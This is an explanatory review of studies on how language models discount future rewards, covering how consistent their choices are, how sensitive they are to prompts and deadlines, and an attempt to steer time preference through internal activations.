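In an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (2025), language models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, money at that delay has a weight of one half. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

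*Utility Engineering* concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve isn't enough to show this, because the weight also depends on the discount rate. With hyperbolic discounting, the weight after t months is 1/(1 + kt), so at 60 months it is 63% if k is 0.01 but only 8% if k is 0.2. The main analysis also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so it covers only models that behaved as if they had a stable time preference.

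Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured how steeply language models discount delayed rewards, using a 27-question test that psychologists give to people. Human control subjects have a discount rate, k, of about 0.013 a day on this test. The models' rates were below 0.005, about an eighth to a third of the human figure. At the human rate, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. At the models' rates, it is worth at least $67.

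They found these preferences unstable, however. Asking a model to reason step by step made one with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. They also tested whether the smaller model could take a deadline into account. The money was for a purpose with a deadline of one to five years, and the model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum had almost no effect. This model's choice of a later option is therefore poor evidence of patience.

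*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models extra money for waiting and varied both the amount and the delay. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra money is greater and less often when the delay is longer, but most models, including several built to reason before answering, did not do this.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, got more encouraging results from leading models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They gave each model many choices between money now and more money later, and scored how consistent its answers were. They also tested whether it could solve a similar task with a single clear objective, since a model that fails at this can't be making a meaningful trade-off. Most of the recent models scored highly on both. Rewording the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on how patient a model appeared.

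Differences between models probably explain much of the disagreement. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test, only leading commercial models were at least 95% accurate at choosing the option that could arrive in time. Some of the smaller models in this group relied on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

Explicitly prompting a model to favour the present or the future is also different from making small changes in wording. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's choices move between these two kinds of prompt, present-favouring and future-favouring. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. Such a model may answer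 consistently in a laboratory and still take its time preference from whoever writes its instructions.

Even consistent answers wouldn't show how much weight a model gives to later welfare, because the questions are about money, and someone with no pure time preference may still want money sooner to earn interest on it. The model also never receives the money, and its answers may only repeat what people write about personal finance. Questions about deaths or illness at different dates would come closer to the ethical issue, although surveys of people show that such answers depend heavily on the wording.

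Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that developers should control time preference explicitly rather than leave it to training. They tried this on the 4-billion-parameter model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it produced an answer. The strongest version they report multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern shifted the model towards the short term. A slightly stronger version made the model's writing worse. They tested only this small model, so it is uncertain whether a developer could set a larger model's time preference this way.
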